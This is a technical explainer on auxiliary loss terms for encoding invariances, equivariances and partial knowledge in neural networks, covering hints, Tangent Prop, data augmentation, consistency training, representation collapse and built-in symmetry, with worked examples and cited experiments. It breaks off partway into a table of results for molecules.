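# Auxiliary training objectives for encoding invariances and constraints in neural networks

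## What can an extra loss term tell a network that labels do not?

An auxiliary training objective is a loss term or task that designers add to a neural network's main training to give the network a property they want. The main training usually relies only on labelled examples, such as photographs labelled "cow" or patient records labelled "readmitted". Designers often know things about the problem that the labels don't record, for instance that a tilted photograph of a cow still shows a cow, or that a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on the patient's lungs. An auxiliary objective puts this knowledge into a form that a training procedure can use. Researchers have worked on these objectives since about 1990, at first with small networks and now with large language models. They have claimed that the objectives make networks perform better on unfamiliar data and lead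 to better explanations of the networks' outputs.

### Losses, gradients and penalties

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short on the training examples. When the network predicts a quantity, a common loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over the examples. The training program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

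Nothing in this procedure requires the loss to come from labels. Almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights will do. A regulariser, for example, is an added term that expresses a preference among functions whatever the labels are. The best known is the ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights. An auxiliary loss enters the sum in the same way, but it carries knowledge about the particular problem:

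total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The task loss compares the network's outputs with the labels. The auxiliary loss measures how badly the network violates the desired property, and the penalty weight λ determines how much increase in task loss is worth a given reduction in that violation. At λ = 0, the network trains on the labels alone. The size of λ means little by itself because the two losses can be on very different scales. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used λ = 1000 for most of its experiments because that value brought the two terms to a similar magnitude.

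### Many functions fit the same labels

Labels specify what a function should return on the training examples, but many functions can return the same outputs on those examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would classify these pictures correctly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. People would use shape, but the network used position. Its performance fell to chance when the researchers tested it on pictures in which position no longer went with the category.

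Position was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. An ordinary in-distribution test would have missed it, because the test examples come from the same conditions as the training data, typically a random portion that the designers held back, and the position rule works on those pictures. The three rules give different answers only in out-of-distribution testing, which uses examples drawn from different conditions.

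D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To show that this matters at realistic scale, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The choice of seed therefore had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy but a considerable effect on accuracy with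 pixelated images. Ordinary accuracy would not have helped anyone pick the better copies, because the researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's ordinary score and its score on the corrupted images.

The same paper gives an example from epidemiology that doesn't involve a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the duration of the illness. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.7 per day that lasts two days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with a rate of 0.3 that lasts ten days, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. Forecasts that match the early data equally well can differ by orders of magnitude in the number of infections at the peak. Epidemiologists therefore also use other evidence, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet.

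### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights can show what an extra loss term does. Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true answer is always x₁. In the training data, x₂ always equals x₁, much as grass accompanies cows in photographs. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on the training data, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 has a task loss of zero. Such pairs include (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6).

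For the input (1, −1), the true answer is 1 and the model predicts w₁ − w₂. The labels determine only the sum of the weights, so something other than the labels must determine the difference.

With plain gradient training, the initial weights determine the prediction on (1, −1). Because the two features always coincide in training, both weights get the same gradient at every step, so the difference between them never changes. The prediction on (1, −1) equals that difference. If both weights start at zero, they end at (0.5, 0.5) and the model predicts 0.

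A ridge penalty whose coefficient shrinks towards zero also gives (0.5, 0.5), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that sum to 1 (0.5, against 1 for (1, 0)). The prediction is again 0. Preferring small weights is a reasonable default, but it doesn't indicate which of the two features matters.

Suppose instead that the designers know that x₂ is irrelevant, and they add λw₂² alone:

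total loss = task loss + λw₂²

For any λ above zero, only the pair (1, 0) makes both terms zero. The model now correctly predicts 1 on the new input and fits the training data exactly as well as before. It improves only on inputs that the training set never contained, so comparing training losses or in-distribution test scores would show no difference between the two models.

If the designers also keep the ridge penalty, with the same coefficient as the new term, and shrink both coefficients towards zero together, the weights settle at (2/3, 1/3) and the prediction is 1/3. The ridge term pulls towards equal weights, so the new term moves them only part of the way to (1, 0). The method also depends on the designers' knowledge being correct. If they penalise the wrong feature, with λw₁², the model ends at (0, 1) and predicts −1. The training loss is still zero, so they cannot detect the mistake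 from the labels.

The extra term did not reduce accuracy in this example because the good rule and the bad one fit the labels equally well. D'Amour and colleagues take their results to suggest that this may often be so, and that steering a model towards the right rule need not reduce in-distribution accuracy. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the best in-distribution predictor has to use the misleading feature. Ross and colleagues describe a case that looks like such a conflict. A model of readmission risk for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had a lower risk because they had received better care. A loss term that removes the asthma rule should be expected to worsen the model's score on those records. A drop in in-distribution accuracy therefore does not always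 mean that an auxiliary objective has failed.

### Four kinds of statement

Some auxiliary objectives encode an invariance, a requirement that the output stay the same when the input is transformed in a given way. For example, a classifier should still label a photograph of a dog "dog" after the photograph is rotated by ten degrees. Equivariance is the related requirement that the output change in a known way. If the dog moves left in the frame, the predicted box around it should move left by the same distance. Designers can also pursue either property through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples, with labels kept the same for invariance or changed to match for equivariance.

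A partial specification is knowledge that narrows down the correct answer, or the correct function, without fully determining it. *Monotonicity Hints* (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, 1996) gives the example of a bank screening credit card applicants. The bank does not know any applicant's true probability of default, but it can expect that probability to fall as salary rises, and it can train a flexible model to match that expectation.

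An auxiliary task trains the network to predict something besides the main answer. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained a network to choose a steering direction from a simulated view of the road, and also to predict the position of the centre line and several other facts about the scene. All these outputs used one shared layer of internal features, so a feature learned for finding the line was also available for steering.

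The remaining kind of information concerns the reasons for an answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A radiologist could mark the token as irrelevant, and the designers could add a loss term that penalises any influence of the marked pixels on the output. An annotation that instead marks the parts of an input that justify the label is called a rationale.

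These kinds overlap. In the worked example, the term λw₂² encodes an invariance, since the answer should stay the same when x₂ changes, but it also encodes the claim that x₂ is not a reason for the answer. Ross and colleagues penalise the squared slope of the (log) output with respect to features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. In the two-weight model, the slope of the output with respect to x₂ is w₂, so penalising its square gives the same term. In practice, the kinds differ in what someone has to supply: a transformation, a rule, a second set of labels, or annotations of the inputs.

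### The origin in "hints"

The idea has two origins, both from 1990 and both called hints. According to Caruana, Steven Suddarth and Yannick Kergosien gave a network extra outputs, chosen so that learning them would force useful concepts into its internal features. Auxiliary tasks descend from this approach. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, at the California Institute of Technology, instead added further error terms to the main output, and penalties descend from those.

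In *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992), Abu-Mostafa defines a hint as any property that the target function is known to have, or formally, as a set of functions that includes the target. In the worked example, the labels confine the model to the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the hint that x₂ is irrelevant confines it to the line w₂ = 0. The two lines cross at (1, 0). In *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets* (1991), Al-Mashouq and Reed likewise argued that hints shrink the space of solutions and therefore make learning faster.

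Abu-Mostafa trains a model on a hint by generating examples of it, measuring how far the model disagrees with each one, and averaging these errors. For an invariance, the error is the squared difference between the outputs on two inputs that should give the same answer. He treats the labelled examples as another hint, numbered zero. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the errors for all the hints. With one hint besides the labels, this sum is the general formula given earlier, up to an overall scale. He also requires a hint's error to be zero for a perfect model, since otherwise the hint could rule out the function the designers are looking for. Soft preferences such as the ridge penalty do not meet this condition, because a correct model rarely has weights of zero.

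His later review, *Hints* (1995), stresses that hints are known independently of the training examples. It illustrates their use in forecasting foreign-exchange markets, where the data are so noisy that examples alone are a poor guide.

### Accuracy and explanation

The second claimed benefit, better explanations, concerns attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each input feature influenced the output. In a text, each word or word fragment gets a score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to compute these scores. They include deleting a word and measuring how the output changes, and taking the slope of the output with respect to the word's numerical representation.

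Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people consider good reasons. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well it reflects what determined the model's output. Clarity is how easily a person can read and use the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Sun lists clarity among the qualities that human raters commonly score in written explanations.

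Accuracy measures how well a network's outputs match the truth, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the network, so neither can be inferred from the other. In the worked example, an attribution that gives equal scores to x₁ and x₂ is entirely faithful to the model (0.5, 0.5), which fails on new data, but would be unfaithful to the model (1, 0), which succeeds.

Ross and colleagues trained a poor model whose explanation was still informative. They put a grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit, and made its shade depend on the digit in training but random in testing. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. Two attribution methods both highlighted the patch, correctly showing that the network relied on it.

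An explanation that is useful to people is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For similar reasons, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of the explanation or human-provided labels, since an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes too.

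Nobody can directly read a large network's decision process, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as removing the highlighted words to see whether the prediction weakens. Sun reports that conclusions from these tests can vary between tasks and between models, and says that how to validate faithfulness measures is still an open problem. Her survey also covers the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, which often raises accuracy but can misrepresent what produced the answer.

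## How does a loss term make a network invariant to a transformation?

The most direct way to train an invariance into a network is Abu-Mostafa's invariance hint, which penalises the difference between the outputs on an input and on a transformed copy. Write f(x) for the output on an input x, and gx for the input after a transformation g, such as a rotation by ten degrees. The loss for this pair is

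(f(x) − f(gx))²

Designers can use unlabelled inputs because the formula doesn't include the true answer. They only need to know that x and gx have the same answer.

Suppose a network gives an image of an upright dog a score of 0.9 and the rotated image a score of 0.5. The gradient of the pair loss pushes the higher score down and the lower score up equally. The loss is zero whenever the two scores are equal, whether at 0.9, 0.7 or 0, so the network has to learn the right score from the labelled examples, through the task loss.

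Abu-Mostafa writes that building an invariance into the structure of the network, when possible, gives the full benefit of the hint. He offers the loss term for properties that designers cannot build in. A loss term makes a network invariant only as far as training reduces the loss, and it does not guarantee invariance on inputs unlike those in training.

### Penalising the slope along a transformation

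Comparing a network's outputs for an input and its transformed copy requires a transformation of some definite size. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) shrinks that size to zero and penalises the derivative of the output with respect to the transformation, rather than the difference between two outputs.

They worked with images of handwritten digits, 16 pixels by 16, so each image is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with 256 dimensions. Rotating the image gradually moves this point along a curve. The direction in which the curve leaves the original image is called the tangent vector, t. For a small angle α, the rotated image is approximately x + αt, and the output changes by approximately α(t·∇f). Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each pixel, and t·∇f multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If small rotations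 leave the output unchanged, t·∇f is zero. The penalty is therefore

(t·∇f)²

To find t, the program rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel, and divides by the angle. Rotated pixels land between grid positions, so the program interpolates the grey levels. It also blurs the image slightly so that the grey levels change smoothly with the angle. The vector t is large at the edges of the pen strokes and zero in blank areas. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, and Simard and colleagues describe the computation it requires as negligible.

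Most of the extra computation happens during training. To obtain t·∇f, the program passes the tangent vector t forward through a linearised copy of the network, which replaces each nonlinear function between layers with its slope. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. Each tangent vector therefore adds roughly one forward and one backward pass per training example.

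A few tangent vectors can cover many transformations, because small transformations combine by addition. If the output has zero slope along both horizontal and vertical shifts, it also has zero slope along every diagonal shift. Six tangent vectors are enough for all small shifts, rotations, stretches and shears of a flat image. If designers know that the output should change at a certain rate k, they can penalise (t·∇f − k)² instead.

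The penalty controls the output only near the training inputs. The output can have zero slope at an upright image and still change after thirty degrees of rotation, when the image has moved far from the straight line x + αt. For digits, this limit is partly an advantage, since the invariance holds only for small distortions, and a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

### Training on transformed copies

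Data augmentation is the more familiar way to teach an invariance. Simard and colleagues objected that the user has to choose the size of the distortions and the number of copies, and that the copies resemble the originals so closely that each adds little information, which slows training. Even so, for small transformations augmentation has almost the same effect as the slope penalty.

To see why, suppose the program trains on x + at instead of x, where a is a random number with mean zero and variance σ², and keeps the label y. For small a,

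f(x + at) ≈ f(x) + a(t·∇f) + ½a²c

where c is the curvature of f along t, that is, the rate at which its slope changes in that direction. The squared error is (f(x + at) − y)². When the program averages it over a, the terms that contain a to the first power cancel out, and a² becomes σ²:

expected loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²(t·∇f)² + σ²(f(x) − y)c

The result is the ordinary loss, plus the Tangent Prop penalty weighted by σ², plus a term that multiplies the fitting error by the curvature.

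Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed training that adds independent random noise to every input feature, so that the penalty covers slopes in all directions. The curvature term can be negative without limit, so it is unsuitable as part of a loss to minimise directly. Bishop showed that designers can drop it because its average is too small to matter. At the minimum of the total loss, the output differs from the average label for inputs like x by an amount of order σ², so the curvature term averages out to order σ⁴. Individual labels can still be noisy, since only their average enters the argument. He found a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, except that the squared slopes are weighted more heavily when the output is close to 0 or 1.

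Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, extended the analysis from added noise to transformations such as rotations, and gave a formula that is exact for transformations of any size:

augmented loss = original loss + average of (f(x) − f(gx))² + 2 × average of (f(x) − y)(f(gx) − f(x))

The squared difference in the middle is the invariance hint. Augmentation therefore includes Abu-Mostafa's loss with a fixed weight of one, and designers can strengthen it only by using larger transformations. The last average measures whether the network's errors correlate with the changes in its output under the transformation. It is zero if the network is already invariant, or if f(x) equals the average label for x.

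The approximation fails for large transformations because the neglected terms of order σ⁴ matter, so making σ very large doesn't have the same effect as a very large penalty weight. If the network isn't flexible enough to fit the average label, the error term doesn't vanish, and the two methods can lead to different functions. Bishop's derivation also assumes a large data set. Leen points out that his result concerns only the best weights. It doesn't show that the two methods reach them at the same speed or by the same path, so experiments are needed to find out which works better in practice.

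### Unlabelled pairs and collapse

Augmentation in this form needs a label for every example, but the pair loss does not. That matters when labels are scarce and unlabelled data are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning uses both kinds of data, often with a loss of this form:

total loss = task loss on labelled examples + λ × average of d(f(x), f(x̂)) on unlabelled examples

Here x̂ is an altered copy of x, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. Consistency training trains a model to respond alike to two versions of an input that differ only in something irrelevant. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes a simple version, the Π-Model, in which d is the mean squared difference. The two outputs differ because the program randomly distorts the input or switches off random parts of the network. Another version, unsupervised data augmentation,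 compares the two sets of predicted probabilities using KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) applies this method to text, including tasks where every word gets its own label. Researchers have since applied consistency training to large language models, using pairs of prompts.

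If a consistency loss is used alone, a network can reduce it to zero by ignoring its input and always giving the same output. Such a network has collapsed and is useless. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) notes this problem and adds another loss term that pushes each prediction towards a single class. This rules out a network that spreads its probability evenly over all classes, but not one that puts every input in the same class.

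The task loss rules out a constant output as long as λ, the weight on the inconsistency term, is not too large. Suppose half the labels are 0 and half are 1. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and no inconsistency, so its total loss is 0.25 whatever λ is. Suppose a useful network has a task loss of 0.05 and an average squared difference of 0.02 between paired outputs. Its total loss is 0.05 + 0.02λ, which is higher than the constant network's when λ is above 10.

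Many image models learn only from unlabelled pictures, so they have no task loss to stop them from giving every picture the same output. A common remedy is a contrastive loss, which rewards similar outputs for two transformed copies of the same picture and penalises similar outputs for different pictures. A constant output therefore no longer minimises the loss.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that a network can avoid collapse without this contrast. Their program makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and passes both through the same network. A small additional network, the predictor, then transforms one of the two outputs, and the loss compares the result with the other output. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two always point in the same direction. Avoiding collapse depends on a stop-gradient, which treats the other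 output as a fixed target during the update, so the update can move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse.

Chen and He trained this system on ImageNet with and without the stop-gradient, then tested the learned features by training a simple classifier on them. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1 and the outputs became constant. In that case the classifier reached 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, compared with 67.7% when the stop-gradient was used.

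The stop-gradient does not work without the predictor. The loss has two halves, with each copy serving once as the fixed target. Without the predictor, each half supplies the gradient for one of the two outputs. The combined gradient has the same direction as the ordinary gradient and half its size, so the stop-gradient changes only the size of the step. Chen and He again measured 0.1% accuracy without the predictor.

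In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) emphasize that a stop-gradient changes only the direction in which training moves the weights. The loss for any given weights stays the same, so a constant output scores as well as it did before. They studied a classifier that learns a representation for each label as well as for each image, so mapping everything to one point gives a loss of zero. This solution does not exist with ordinary fixed labels. On handwritten digits without a stop-gradient, training accuracy first rose and then fell, even while the loss kept decreasing. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the labels' representations remained apart.

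In their mathematical model, the collapse comes from examples that the network cannot classify consistently, for instance because of wrong labels. Without such examples, the representations need not collapse, but even a small fraction of them is enough to slowly pull the classes together after the early gains. Yao and colleagues add that a stop-gradient makes collapse unlikely over a training run of normal length, though it can still happen in rare cases.

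Semi-supervised methods also use stop-gradients, although their labels already discourage collapse. They usually hold the output on the clean input fixed and adjust the output on the altered input to match it. *AlphaMatch* (2020) says this probably works better because information passes only from the clean input to the altered one, so the consistency loss interferes less with learning from the labels, but it calls a full theoretical explanation an open question.

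### When the output should change too

If the output should change along with the input, the loss compares the output on the transformed input with the transformed output on the original:

‖f(gx) − g·f(x)‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference when the output is several numbers. The g in front of f(x) is the change the output should undergo, such as the shift of the predicted box when the dog moves. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves outputs unchanged.

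This loss needs no labels, but a similar one does. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (Elhag, Rusch and colleagues, 2024) trains networks with a loss that compares f(gx) with g·y, the transformed label. They note that data augmentation is the special case in which this loss has weight one and the ordinary task loss has weight zero. They compare f(gx) with g·f(x) only to measure how equivariant a trained network is. A network that places every dog half a metre too far to the left, in both the original and shifted pictures, has a large error against the labels but no equivariance error, so only the loss that uses labels penalises it.

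Designers also have to know how the transformation should act on the output. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* that this is difficult for cropping, because cropping irreversibly removes part of the picture and the corresponding change to the network's features is not clearly defined. They therefore leave cropping out of their equivariance loss and use flips, changes of scale and rotations by 90 degrees. They apply the loss to features in the middle of the network, which still form a grid over the picture, so a rotation by 90 degrees just rearranges the cells. The features can collapse here too, because a grid with the same values in every cell looks the same after any rotation. Lee and colleagues use a contrastive version of the loss, with features from other pictures as the contrast.

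An equivariance loss on examples checks only the inputs and transformations that the program happens to sample, and each check costs an extra forward pass. Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, penalise the weights instead. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For each transformation g, one can transform the input, apply W, and undo the transformation on the output. Averaging the resulting matrices over all transformations gives an equivariant matrix, P(W), and no other equivariant matrix lies closer to W. The penalty is

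‖W − P(W)‖²

the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

As an example for rotations in the plane, suppose W doubles the first coordinate of a point and replaces the second with zero. Applying W to the point (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which a quarter turn moves to (0, 2). In the opposite order, the quarter turn moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), and W then gives (0, 0). The two results are a distance of 2 apart, so W is not equivariant. Its average over all rotations, P(W), is the identity matrix. W − P(W) has diagonal entries 1 and −1 and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is 2. The equivariance loss for a point at distance 1 from the centre, averaged over all angles, is also 2.

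Berndt and Stühmer prove that the worst equivariance error over all transformations is at least the distance between W and P(W) and at most twice that distance. For a network with many layers, they show that the error is at most a constant times the sum of the layers' distances, provided that the nonlinear functions between the layers are equivariant. A penalty of zero therefore guarantees an equivariant network. A network with a positive penalty might still be equivariant, since deviations in different layers might cancel.

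Designers can also restrict the weights outright while leaving some freedom. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of points in three dimensions that rotate about a vertical axis. Of the nine independent ways to vary a three-by-three matrix, three preserve equivariance exactly. Four more break it mildly by mixing the vertical coordinate with the horizontal ones. The matrix W in the example allows these seven and excludes the other two, which distort the horizontal plane.

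Penalties on the weights also help with a question Leen left open, which is what path the weights take during training. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) show that a network stays equivariant if it starts out exactly equivariant and every update averages over all the transformations. A small deviation at the start can grow, but under some technical conditions, a large enough penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights makes it shrink to zero exponentially fast.

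One experiment used handwritten digits and 90-degree rotations, with networks starting from slightly disturbed equivariant weights. With a penalty coefficient of 1, networks trained on augmented data stayed close to the equivariant weights, while those trained on the plain data drifted considerably. With a coefficient of 0.0001, even the networks trained on augmented data drifted. Augmentation and a penalty on the weights can therefore complement each other.

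### What the network is able to express

All these methods select among the functions that a network can produce. For example, consider points in the plane again, but now suppose the network outputs a single number that should not change when the point is rotated about the origin. A small counterclockwise rotation moves the point (x₁, x₂) in the direction t = (−x₂, x₁). At (1, 0), the rightmost point of the unit circle, t is (0, 1), which is straight up.

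Take first a linear network, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its slopes are w₁ and w₂, so t·∇f = w₂x₁ − w₁x₂. On the circle of radius 1, x₁² and x₂² each average ½ and x₁x₂ averages zero. The tangent penalty averaged over the circle is therefore

(w₁² + w₂²)/2, or |w|²/2

For this network, the tangent penalty is a ridge penalty. It is zero only if both weights are zero, in which case the output is constant. It cannot produce a useful invariant function because the network cannot represent one. Penalising pairs of points gives the same result. For pairs an angle θ apart, the average loss is |w|²(1 − cos θ), which is also zero only for zero weights, unless θ is a full turn.

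If the network uses squares, with f(x) = ax₁² + bx₂², then t·∇f = 2(b − a)x₁x₂ and the average penalty is (b − a)²/2. This is zero whenever a = b, as in x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre.

A single training example shows the difference. Suppose the point (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the circle, has the label 1. The linear network fits it with the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the tangent penalty at that point is zero. Yet the network outputs −1 at the opposite point on the circle. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it applies only at the training point, where the function happens to be flat in the direction of rotation.

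Augmentation does not solve the linear network's problem either. If the program rotates the example by small random angles, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the best weights are about 0.5% larger than before. Bishop's and Leen's results predict this close agreement for small transformations. If the program instead rotates the example through all angles equally, the best weights are both zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere, including at the training point.

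With the squares, the tangent penalty at that one point forces a and b to be equal, and the label sets both to 1. Augmentation over all angles gives the same values. The network is correct on the whole circle after training on one labelled point. Both networks had the same label and invariance, but an auxiliary loss can select the invariant function only if some setting of the weights produces it.

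## Does an invariance loss work better than augmented data or a built-in symmetry?

Designers of the squares network, f(x) = ax₁² + bx₂², could also give both squares the same weight from the start, so that f(x) = a(x₁² + x₂²). This network is invariant to rotation for every value of a, so training only has to find a. Building a symmetry into the architecture, as in this simple case, means restricting a network so that no setting of its weights can break the symmetry. Built-in symmetry is the main alternative to an invariance loss and to data augmentation.

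### What each method guarantees

A built-in symmetry holds throughout training and on all inputs, including those unlike the training data, though digital images are a partial exception. Rotating a square photograph by 30 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame, so even a network designed for rotations can respond differently to the rotated copy. Designers have to choose the symmetry in advance and make every layer preserve it. Elhag and colleagues point out that such layers often need more computation and may limit the functions the network can represent.

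Neither an invariance loss nor augmentation changes the architecture. Both push the network towards the symmetry on inputs like the training examples, but as *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* stresses, neither guarantees how symmetric the trained network will be. The final value of Berndt and Stühmer's penalty on the weights, by contrast, does give a limit on the error. An invariance loss usually requires an extra forward pass for each training example, and designers have to choose λ. Augmentation avoids both, but the network may need many passes through the data to benefit. Neither method slows the network after training.

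None of these guarantees concerns accuracy. A collapsed network, for example, has zero invariance error. Experiments therefore need to measure both how far the outputs depart from the symmetry and how accurate they are.

### The Tangent Prop experiments

Simard and colleagues tested their slope penalty on 480 images of handwritten digits. They kept 160 images for testing and trained networks on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 of the others. The penalty covered horizontal and vertical shifts. The network had 1,060 adjustable weights, many reused at different places in the image, so its design already partly handled shifts.

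The Tangent Prop paper presents the result as an advantage over ordinary training, but it plots the test errors without giving exact figures. With 160 test images, a single image changes the error by 0.6 percentage points. The experiment also didn't include a network trained on shifted copies, so it doesn't show whether the penalty works better than augmentation.

Their other experiment did make that comparison, on a toy problem. A network with one input and one output had to learn a function with three flat stretches. They trained it either with augmentation, using nine points, three on each stretch, or with Tangent Prop, using one point on each stretch and penalising the slope there. Augmentation needed about 8,000 passes through its training set to reach stable performance, and Tangent Prop needed 1,300. Each pass took nine forward computations with augmentation and six with Tangent Prop,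 so augmentation took about 72,000 in total and Tangent Prop took 7,800.

Leen compared only the best weights under the two methods, so the result is compatible with a large difference in training speed. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly they could apply each method. They could make the slope penalty very large, but they couldn't move the extra training points far, because the function is flat only over short distances.

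*Tangent distance*, a later chapter that describes the same two experiments, says that researchers had done few others with the method. It also warns that the invariance is a very strong constraint, so a network with too little capacity will not benefit from it.

### How the answer depends on data and computation

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a built-in symmetry with augmentation over a wide range of conditions. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at the next. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it.

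One of their networks was a standard transformer, the general-purpose design behind most language models. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, or GATr, which has a similar structure but is exactly equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. They trained both at many sizes, with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per network, and fitted curves to the best loss for each amount of computation C:

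standard transformer: loss ≈ 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss ≈ 0.14 / C^0.236

Over the whole range, the equivariant network's loss was about half that of the standard one. According to the fitted curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, C, the measure of computation, is an idealised count of operations. Two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant network's many small operations use the hardware inefficiently. Much of its advantage could therefore disappear in practice until engineers write faster code for equivariant layers.

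To study the effect of data, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With the largest data set, each network saw every example only once. The equivariant network kept its advantage, and augmentation made no difference, presumably because new scenes already show objects in new orientations. With small data sets, the standard transformer fell much further behind, but augmentation closed the gap if the network went through the data thousands of times. In this experiment, augmentation made up for a lack of data but did not provide the equivariant network's saving in computation.

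The best size for a network also depended on whether the symmetry was built in. At low compute budgets, the best equivariant networks had far fewer weights than the best standard ones. In the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the best number of weights by about 4.8 for the equivariant network and by two for the standard one, so the best sizes become more similar as budgets grow. These results come from one task and two designs. The largest budget was about a million times smaller than that of the largest language models of the time, so the curves may not hold at that scale.

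Other evidence supports a built-in symmetry when data are limited. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) describes networks that mark brain tumours in medical scans, scored by how well the marked region overlaps with the true one (1 is perfect). A network with built-in equivariance to changes of scale scored 0.882 without augmentation, while an ordinary network scored 0.846 even with augmentation. The difference is not large compared with the spread around each average, which was above 0.1.

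The thesis *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) likewise reports that equivariant networks had mostly succeeded where data were limited, inputs were heavily distorted, or images lay on a curved surface such as a sphere. They had not improved results on large collections of ordinary photographs such as ImageNet, where augmentation and the choice of optimiser seemed to matter more.

Engineers have used both built-in symmetry and augmentation for molecules. Nordenfors and Flinth cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a prominent equivariant model, and its successor AlphaFold 3 as a success for augmentation.

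### Equivariance as a second task

Brehmer and colleagues did not test an auxiliary loss, but Elhag and colleagues compared all three approaches. For the auxiliary loss, they used their own method, REMUL, which trains an ordinary network on the original labels and, as a second task, on rotated examples with rotated labels.

In one test, networks predicted where particles would be after moving under Newton's laws for 100 time steps. Larger penalty weights made the transformer more equivariant and more accurate, on both ordinary and out-of-distribution test data. With a large weight, it was more accurate than a transformer trained with augmentation. Compared with networks that have built-in symmetry, it was competitive with GATr and outperformed the SE(3)-Transformer. The SE(3)-Transformer's equivariance error was practically zero, yet even the augmented transformer predicted slightly better.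 Because the symmetry was exact in this task, the SE(3)-Transformer's lower accuracy must come from something else in its design or training.

Results for real molecules were less consistent. The networks had to predict the three-dimensional structures of eight small molecules as they moved, with 500 training examples for each. Here Elhag and colleagues compared an equivariant graph network, which treats the atoms as connected points, with an ordinary graph network trained in three ways. These are the errors for four of the molecules (mean squared error × 100):

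| Molecule | Built-in symmetry | Ordinary network | With augmentation | With REMUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 14.41 | 9.26 | 13.70 | 9.28 |
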